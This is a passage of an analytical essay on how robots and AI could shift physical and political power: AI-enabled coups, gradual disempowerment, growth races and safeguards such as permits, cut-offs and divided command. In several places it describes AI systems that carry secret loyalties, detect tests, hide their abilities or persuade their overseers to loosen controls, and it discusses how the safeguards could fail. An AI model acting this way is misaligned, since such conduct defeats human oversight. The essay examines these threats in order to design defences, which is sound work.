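An AI would also have rivals. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen writes that AIs in China and AIs in America seem unlikely to collude much. If a dozen companies ran a dozen unrelated models, an AI that took control of one fleet of robots would face all the other fleets. This is a good argument against a sudden global takeover, but a weaker one against a takeover of a single country where one or two suppliers dominate. The current market is not reassuring, since Chinese companies ship nearly all the world's humanoid robots.

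### Fewer people who can refuse an order

A human could also command the machines. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of many other people, which such groups have always needed. They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone with access to the training process could give AI systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons.

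Robots matter most for the first two. A secretly loyal robot army can do more damage than a secretly loyal chatbot that leaks documents and gives bad advice, because the army can occupy a parliament. Alt and colleagues expect military automation to cut the number of people who have to agree to a coup from thousands to a few at the top.

A simple model shows how much the number could matter. If an order needs *n* people, and each would refuse with probability *q* regardless of what the others do, the chance that everyone obeys is

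(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing an order, the chance that everyone obeys is about 1 in 23,000 for a group of a thousand, 37 per cent for a hundred and 90 per cent for ten. Real soldiers watch one another, so refusals tend to cluster, and a single refusal rarely stops an operation. A plotter can also choose the ten most loyal people, which makes a small group even safer for the plotter than this calculation implies.

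Soldiers' refusals sometimes bring down governments. The Japan Times (2024) reported that on the night before Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh in August 2024, the army chief met his generals and they decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. He then told Hasina's office that the soldiers would be unable to impose the lockdown. The Week's *Revealed* (2026) relays a later account that military leaders had concluded the government couldn't last and advised Hasina to seek a political solution.

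A few generals made the decision in this case, but the army chief's message was about what the soldiers would do. A robot army could have generals too, but they would lack one of the best reasons for refusing if their robots always fired. A president might also bypass them by commanding the robots directly.

Soldiers who refuse orders can also go on to seize power. In Madagascar in October 2025, soldiers from an elite unit called CAPSAT left their barracks, joined thousands of protesters and told the security forces to "refuse orders to shoot", according to DW. Two days later the president had reportedly fled, and DW's *Madagascar* (2025) noted that the unit claimed control of the military. Its colonel took over as president within days. An army of machines that obeyed only lawful orders would have prevented this takeover, so military robots could protect an elected government from its own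 soldiers. That protection would depend on who defined a lawful order and who could change the definition.

Refusal isn't reliable either. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and other commanders went instead. Human soldiers often fail to check a ruler, but the ruler can't be sure in advance that they will fail. A ruler who had tested the robots would have much less reason to worry that they might refuse orders.

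A human coup could also end in AI rule. Leaders who used AI systems to seize power would have to trust those systems and would have few people left to monitor them.

### How much force already comes from machines

Armies have gone some way towards having machines do the fighting, but mostly by giving soldiers better weapons. Perlo and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that militaries had already deployed AI-controlled drones with lethal intent, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat.

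By most accounts, drones now cause more casualties than artillery in the war in Ukraine, but a pilot usually flies each attack drone by video and chooses the target. Some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch, which helps when jamming breaks the video link, though a person has normally picked the target by then.

Ukraine makes some 2 million drones a year, or about 5,500 a day. If each pilot flew five a day, about 1,100 pilots could fly them all. The real number of pilots is much higher, because crews work in shifts and are spread along a long front, but it is a small part of an army of several hundred thousand. The rest of the army is still essential, because people assemble the drones, attach the explosives, carry them forward, repair the radios and hold the trenches. Ground robots take over some of this work by carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded.

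Armed forces could need fewer people to fire weapons long before they need fewer support staff, such as mechanics and cooks. That would help anyone planning a coup, since support staff may not learn what a mission was for until it is over. But the force would still depend on their work, so it could operate for only a limited time if they turned against it.

Governing a city also takes different skills from destroying tanks. Police have to search buildings, check papers, make arrests and guard prisoners. Robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens, so they would struggle with most of these tasks. Drones could scatter a crowd and cameras could help identify its organisers, so a ruler who relied on fear alone might manage with fewer police. But a ruler who wanted to keep services such as trains running would still need a lot of cooperation. Even the 5,000 four-legged military robots that Metaculus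 forecasters were asked about would be too few to change this.

### Would every state become an oil state?

Rulers also depend on people for money. In AI Frontiers, Binder argues that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped hold rulers to account. Many rulers who live on oil income already neglect their citizens, and he warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

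Part of this argument can be checked against decades of political science research on oil states. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2013) reports that most studies find oil helps autocracies survive. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. Ross also cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

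The best-known challenge is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may differ from others in many ways unrelated to oil, so they used data going back to 1800 and statistically controlled for each country's lasting features. They found no evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data, allowing the effect of oil to change around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The gap was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers.

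They explain the change by who received the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, especially between 1973 and 1976, and began to receive the income themselves. On this account, oil did little for rulers until they controlled the income from it.

If the state owned the robots, the comparison would predict rulers who are very hard to remove. If private companies owned them, the government would still have to collect taxes, but from the owners. Alt and colleagues expect robot fleets to favour a few very large companies, because a fleet needs factories, access to suppliers and a repair network. A government funded by taxes from five such companies would have to keep them happy, instead of 100 million workers.

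The evidence is also stronger for autocracies than for democracies. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and others find it can help bring down democracies in poorer countries. There are too few oil-rich democracies to settle the question. The comparison therefore gives more support to the fear that automation would make existing dictatorships permanent than to the fear that it would turn established democracies into dictatorships.

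Researchers don't agree on how oil keeps autocrats in power. The usual explanation is that people who pay taxes demand something in return, and oil income lets rulers tax less. A field experiment in an Indonesian district supports this. A treatment based on taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, while one based on windfall income did not. In Brazil, a 10 per cent rise in windfall-like federal transfers was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found. But oil income can also pay for repression and give rulers more reason to hold on to power, and robots could do both as well.

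Automated states might be less accountable than any oil state has been. Oil rulers still need soldiers, police and engineers, and a fall in the oil price can empty their treasuries. A ruler whose machines produced everything, including more machines, would depend on neither these people nor the oil price. The population would not necessarily be poor. Several Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens without giving them much say, and cheap robot labour would make such spending easier to afford.

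### Losing control without a takeover

No one would have to plan any of this. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the slow version gradual disempowerment. They distinguish the direct influence people have on institutions when they vote or choose what to buy from the indirect influence they have because companies and governments that need human workers must serve humans reasonably well. AI could weaken both, and losses in one area could cause losses in another, as when companies use their economic power to shape public opinion and then the law.

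Each step could look sensible to the people who take it. A company that keeps human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't. As machines replace people, the government would collect more of its revenue from machines and have less reason to spend money on schools. Voters would still choose their leaders, but those leaders would depend less and less on what voters can offer or withhold.

Alt and colleagues describe how, once machines do most of the work in a place, its owners redesign it around them, as has already happened in some warehouses and ports. People lose the practical knowledge to do the work or even supervise it. Alt and colleagues compare this to the way cities grew up around cars over decades, a change planners are now struggling to reverse.

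In Binder's calculations, removing drivers' cabs, offices and other staff facilities is one of the easiest ways to speed up an automated economy. A mine with no breathable air or a power station with no walkways would be cheaper to build, but people couldn't take over again in an emergency.

Cowen calls the argument for gradual disempowerment one of the smarter ones he has seen but is far from convinced. He asks when humans were ever in control. He notes that any individual already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He expects many competing AIs, plenty of human owners and lasting checks and balances, and he sees no real argument that enough AIs would collude against people.

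However, gradual disempowerment doesn't require collusion. Binder mentions horses, which engines replaced on farms and in armies. Each farmer decided separately to buy a tractor. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, because horses had no shares or votes. People who owned the machines could live very well from them without working, as long as courts and police upheld their claims. If machines also did the policing, those claims would be only as secure as the chain of command controlling the machines.

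Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that these scenarios ignore how people behave. In them, every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks workers and voters would form movements against AI, others would form movements in its favour, and countries would respond differently. People would also act on their expectations, much as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that the approach of very advanced AI could cause before the AI itself arrives.

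This is a fair criticism of any claim that the slide is inevitable. But opposition works best while people still have something to withhold, so it would have to come early, when the harm was hard to see. Opposition would also differ between countries. If one country restricted robots and its neighbour didn't, the neighbour would gain the larger industry, and the first country's voters would have to choose between their jobs and their security.

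### What a two-year lead is worth

Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If two equal countries automate *L* years apart and output doubles every *T* years, the leader produces

2^(*L* ÷ *T*)

times as much as the follower.

| Head start | Doubling every 2 years | Every year | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
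| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

Automated factories could switch to making artillery shells or drones without any defence workers. Binder concludes that a small country with automated industry could field far more firepower than a much more populous country without it.

The lead would be smaller at first, because human-level AI would arrive before the machines needed to automate production. Binder expects electricity generation to double about four years after human-level AI arrives, and again two years later. After those six years, the leader would be generating four times its starting amount of electricity and a country two years behind would be generating twice its starting amount, so the leader would be ahead by a factor of two. The lead would grow to fourfold later, once both economies were fully automated and doubling every year.

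### Could one country outgrow all the others?

If both countries kept doubling at the same pace, the ratio between them would stay at four. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the ratio might keep rising, because growth could speed up as an economy gets larger. Say each country's growth rate is proportional to its size, and one country starts twice as large as the other, growing at 20 per cent a year while the smaller one grows at 10 per cent. With continuous growth, the larger country would be three times the size of the smaller after two and a half years, six times after four years and 11 times after four and a half. The formula gives the larger country an infinite size at five years, so it can describe only part of the process.

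Trade affects whether one country can outgrow the rest, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country automated at once, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined. Davidson thinks a country leading in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

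No country can make everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be costly. Davidson imagines a case in which a cutoff temporarily reduces everyone's output to a third of its former level. He thinks a country might accept that loss if it expected to recover within a year and then dominate permanently.

He finds it much harder to dismiss the objection that followers can copy the leader. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology developed elsewhere. An American AI company would also want customers abroad, since most of the world's factories and manual workers are there. Its systems might teach German workers to build robots in German plants, and the next generation of robots would then start out in Germany. But secrets might be easier to keep if they were held by a few AI systems in a data centre instead of thousands of engineers, because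 there would be fewer people to bribe or recruit as spies.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way this would happen is for a bloc of allies to extend today's export controls on AI chips against authoritarian rivals. Members might hesitate to join in, because a majority of the bloc could later do the same to the others.

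Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial race. One plausible advantage is that a dictatorship can force its people to save, which leaves more output to reinvest in growth. It can also approve mines quickly and ignore the workers it displaces.

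But democracies have mobilised quickly when frightened. American fighter plane output grew faster in the Second World War than Soviet tank output. A listener to the podcast raised another difficulty for planners, that even a superintelligence might find it hard to learn what people want without prices. That would hamper planners more in supplying consumers than in building factories and weapons.

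The podcast also suggests that having twice a rival's output could be worth 30 years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. The figure may come from countries having doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If so, the comparison is weak. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, which is three doublings, but American weapons are not 90 years ahead of British ones. Twice as many factories would give a country more weapons, but the weapons would be better only if the country also did more research and kept the results to itself.

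### Nuclear weapons and early action

Davidson sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force, though this could easily decide the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its few dozen nuclear warheads have been enough to make any invasion extremely dangerous. Invading a larger nuclear power would be extremely dangerous even for a country with four times as many drones. The leading country would have to find missile submarines and shoot down nearly every warhead, which takes new technology as well as more production. A country with an economy 16 times the size of its rival's might eventually manage it.

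Nuclear weapons deter invasion better than they deter a rival's industrial growth. Few would believe a government that threatened nuclear war over its neighbour's robot factories. Threats of sabotage, a blockade or a conventional strike on chip plants would be more credible, and the mines and power stations of an industrial explosion would be easy to see from space.

A rival that planned to act would have a strong reason to act early. If the leader's industry doubled every year, each year the rival waited would leave it facing an industry twice as large, and it couldn't count on the stronger side to keep its promises. The leader would know this, and might strike first or hide what it was building. Early action therefore makes it less likely that one country could quietly outgrow the rest, but it raises the risk of war while the two sides are still close to equal.

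## What could keep physical power under human control?

A government has less reason to attack a rival's factories early if it can see what they make and knows that people can stop the machines. Inspection and human control are both easier to arrange for robots than for molecular machines. Governments can count, license and inspect a robot industry's mines and factories, but a molecular machine might come out of a single laboratory. Safeguards would have to work before such a machine existed, by limiting what AI systems can design, which laboratories they can use and what materials they can order.

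### Counting robots and their parts

The cheapest safeguard is to track how robotics is developing, since a few analysts would cost very little compared with the industry they watched. Coefficient Giving offers funding to people who will follow the data, computing power and supply chains behind robotics, find parts that only one country or company makes, and work out who is building military robots. It also wants to know when robots could operate at scale in varied places without human maintenance.

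Public data on robots is currently inadequate. Counts of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. Governments could require manufacturers to report how many robots they make, which AI model controls each one, and how long the robots work before a person steps in. Governments would also need to count robots with limited abilities, since a software update could make millions of them capable at once.

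Inspectors could compare the number of registered robots with sales of precision reducers, the gear units robots use, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with the material on site. By Denain and Rivière's parts list, a humanoid contains about 22 reducers. At 10 million humanoids a year, factories would use 220 million, and a 1 per cent error in the count would be enough to hide the reducers for 100,000 robots. That is far below the 8 million or more robots that AI might need to maintain itself, but it could be enough for a coup. Counting reducers would therefore give better warning of self-sufficient AI than of a small private robot army.

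### Testing before sale

Perlo and colleagues propose mandatory testing and certification, clearer rules on who pays when a robot causes harm, and industry standards until legislation is in place. Manufacturers could sell a robot only after it passed the tests, as with aircraft. But a robot that keeps learning may behave differently a month after it passes.

Current robot standards mostly aim to prevent harmful collisions. Alt and colleagues point out that these standards don't cover a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The European Union's AI Act treats most advanced robots as high-risk and requires monitoring, human oversight and cybersecurity for them. Alt and colleagues say there are no good technical ways to meet these requirements yet, and Perlo and colleagues find the Act's overlap with the EU's machinery rules confusing.

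Realistic tests are slow and expensive, and a capable model may recognise a simulation and behave better in it. Testing is therefore a reasonable safeguard against accidents, but a weak one against an AI that behaves well until it has something to gain. Safety measures can also reduce performance. On IS-Bench, a test of household safety, making models reason about safety first made them safer but much worse at their tasks.

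### Switching robots off

A permanent network link makes a fleet easier to shut down but also easier to capture. One possible compromise is to have each robot stop by itself unless it receives a new permit every day, so that cutting the link would stop it. If several independent bodies had to issue the permits jointly, any one of them could halt the fleet without being able to command it. But a failure of the permit system would also stop robots in hospitals and power stations, so those sites would need trained people in reserve.

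A stop button on every robot would let people nearby halt it. Vandals could misuse the button, but a person who can only stop a robot is much less dangerous than one who can command it.

A second way to stop robots helps only if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If the permits failed to stop 1 per cent of 500 million robots, 5 million would keep running. A separate power cut-off with its own 1 per cent failure rate would reduce that to 50,000, but if one faulty update could disable both, all 5 million could still keep running.

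People would also have to maintain the cut-offs, because robots that maintained them could remove them. If inspecting each robot's cut-off took 15 minutes a year, 500 million robots would need about 62,500 full-time inspectors, not counting travel time. That is affordable, but the number of inspectors would have to grow in proportion to the number of robots.

### Dividing command of the machines

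Tyler Cowen expects many competing AIs to keep one another in check. A government could require such a balance by barring any one model from running more than a fifth of the country's robots.

Suppose that each of five models has an independent 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. The chance that at least one is dangerous would be 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if a single model ran all the robots. But the chance that three or more are dangerous, which would put most of the robots at risk, would be under 1 per cent. The country would accept more frequent trouble in return for a much smaller chance of losing control altogether. Using several models works less well if they share training data or were built from the same earlier model, because they may then share faults. Each company would also have fewer robots to learn from, so progress might be slower.

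Military robots could run on separate models, networks and update systems from civilian ones. An attacker who captured a delivery fleet would then gain no weapons, and a general who controlled the army would not automatically control the power stations. Changes to the military robots' rules could require approval from several institutions, such as the president, the legislature and the courts. Keeping the systems separate would duplicate a lot of engineering and slow the army's access to civilian improvements. It would also do little to stop factories from switching from tractors to weapons.

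### Keeping people in the supply chain

Coefficient Giving asks whether people could make AI more reliant on humans. A government could reserve certain tasks for human workers, such as repairing chip-making machines or restarting a power grid, and pay enough people to stay skilled at them.

This would cost little at first. Paying all 2.2 million people in today's chip industry $70,000 each would come to about $150 billion a year, or roughly 0.1 per cent of world output. By Binder's reasoning, if people kept one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. After that, the rule would start to hold back growth, and the pressure to drop it would increase.

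The dependence on human workers also has to be real. If robots could do a reserved job but the law forbade it, reserving the job would protect people only while somebody enforced the law. The best steps to reserve are those that rely on knowledge machines don't have, but companies will want to record that knowledge. Employing many people in several countries would also help, since a small group is easier to bribe or threaten.

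### Safeguards for molecular machines

The first barrier to dangerous molecular machines would be restricting access to AI models that can design them. Developers and outside experts could test models for the necessary skills to decide which ones to restrict. The same skills are useful for designing medicines, so restrictions would slow some valuable research. They would also fail if a model hid its abilities during testing or if another developer released a similar model without restrictions.

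Coefficient Giving is interested in controls on automated cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines do the experiments. It thinks a system that could operate a biological laboratory by itself might already pose a catastrophic risk. Cloud laboratories could check who their customers are, keep records and have a scientist approve unusual work.

Many companies that make DNA to order already compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. This screening costs little, but it works better against a known virus than against a new machine unlike anything on the list. Experiments on hard materials need rarer equipment, such as microscopes that work in extreme cold and ultra-high vacuum, so a register of the laboratories that own it would be short and cheap to maintain.

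The barriers that contain self-copying machines have to be more reliable than the safeguards for robots, because if one machine escapes and can survive outdoors, there may soon be as many as if nobody had tried to stop it. If a shutdown misses 1 per cent of a robot fleet, by contrast, people can hunt down the robots that are still running.

### What governments have put in writing

International talks have concentrated on weapons. A review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the member states gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The states put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding.

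Most governments wanted more, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft from about two in the morning that called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The Swiss presidency called the outcome a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted that it included no mandate to negotiate binding rules.

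A narrow definition of autonomous weapons could weaken even a binding treaty. Breaking Defense reports that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if people can neither oversee it nor switch it off. A ban that used this definition would allow almost every system an army might want. A treaty that used the usual definition still wouldn't cover the robots that run mines and power stations.

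Governments have put little in writing about military AI, and much of it concerns nuclear weapons. At a summit in Seoul, 60 countries adopted a non-binding pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in talks, and the White House put it in a written statement (Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024)). Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither the United States nor China joined a broader declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026.

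In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments published accounts of a Washington summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The Chinese list, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a planned memorandum on military crises, but no promise to keep humans in control.

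Two months later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had made a broader promise, agreeing that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. At the same meeting Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

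Even if both countries kept the promise as Bessent worded it, one person could satisfy it by approving a whole campaign. The promise would offer some protection against an AI that started a war by itself, but none against a president with an obedient robot army.

Britain has proposed something wider. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The official text, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four guardrails:

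- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain hopes to turn these guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. No other country has committed to the compact yet, and the guardrails don't mention robots. But the first and third would be a natural basis for rules on shut-offs and certification.

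### Would competition undo the safeguards?

In AI Frontiers, Binder doubts that restraint would last, because investors could build an automated economy almost anywhere and would make enormous profits. If one American state banned robots, the factories would move to a neighboring one. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both gave them up, they would still have to stop every other country. The temptation to build robots would remain, and Binder expects that someone would eventually allow it.

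This is a very good argument against a ban. If two countries started with equal output and one stopped growing while the other doubled its output every year, the first would have a thirty-second of its rival's output after five years. The argument is much weaker against safeguards that slow growth only slightly. If testing, permits and human staff cut a country's growth rate by a tenth, it would still have about 70 per cent of its rival's output after five years. A government might accept that, particularly if it had allies, although the gap would keep growing.

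Countries that control scarce parts could also pressure others to adopt safeguards. China makes most of the magnets used in compact robot motors, while the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that both sides relaxed some export controls and that China suspended its restrictions on rare earths until November 2026. Yet in September the White House was still asking for rare earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

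So far, governments have used this leverage mainly in trade disputes and technological rivalry. It may also weaken as they use it. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the American chips they were allowed to buy because they were trying to build their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind.

Another reply to Binder is that rivals may fear the same disaster. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) points out that Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons in the 1970s without trusting each other, because they thought unlimited competition was more dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* presents loss of control over AI as a risk that China and the United States share. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argues that the two countries could agree on measures to prevent accidents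 without unrealistic limits on military innovation.

The nuclear comparison is weaker because limiting missiles saved countries money, while limiting robots would mean giving up the income they produce. Shared fear is therefore more likely to produce narrow rules, such as a ban on robots servicing their own shut-offs, than a limit on how many robots a country can have.

Each side would also need to catch cheating before it mattered. Suppose a country agreed to stop expanding its robot industry but secretly started another, 1 per cent as large, that doubled every year. The hidden industry would be 8 per cent as large as the declared one after three years and 64 per cent after six. Inspectors would have a few years to notice the mines, power stations and orders for gears. If the hidden industry doubled every six months, it would reach 64 per cent in three years.

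Software would be much harder to verify than factories. Two robots that look identical can run different models, and no army will readily let a rival examine its software. An agreement about the number and location of machines is therefore more realistic than one about what their AI will do.

### What if the AI itself can't be trusted?

Nobody can yet confirm that an AI is trustworthy. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham in which Britain's AI Security Institute warns that nobody has found a way to ensure a model always does what its developers want.

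If the AI directing the machines is untrustworthy, physical safeguards can limit how many it controls and how quickly it gains more. They can also increase the number of people it would have to deceive. These safeguards give people more time, but they don't make the AI safe. An AI much more capable than its guards might eventually persuade them to relax the rules, perhaps with good economic arguments. The extra time helps only if researchers use it to find ways to check what an AI's aims are.

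The safeguards would also have to work without the AI's help. If the AI designed the cut-off switches, wrote the permit software and checked the equipment records, people would be relying on the system they were trying to guard against. The most important parts should be simple enough for human engineers to build and inspect, even if that makes them more expensive.

If the AI turned out to be trustworthy, some of this effort would have been unnecessary. But an AI that faithfully obeyed its owner would also obey a dictator, so divided command and shared power to stop the machines would still matter. A trustworthy AI could also help by refusing unlawful orders, as soldiers sometimes do. This would conflict with a simple reading of the British principle, because a robot army that refused a president's order would be outside the president's control.
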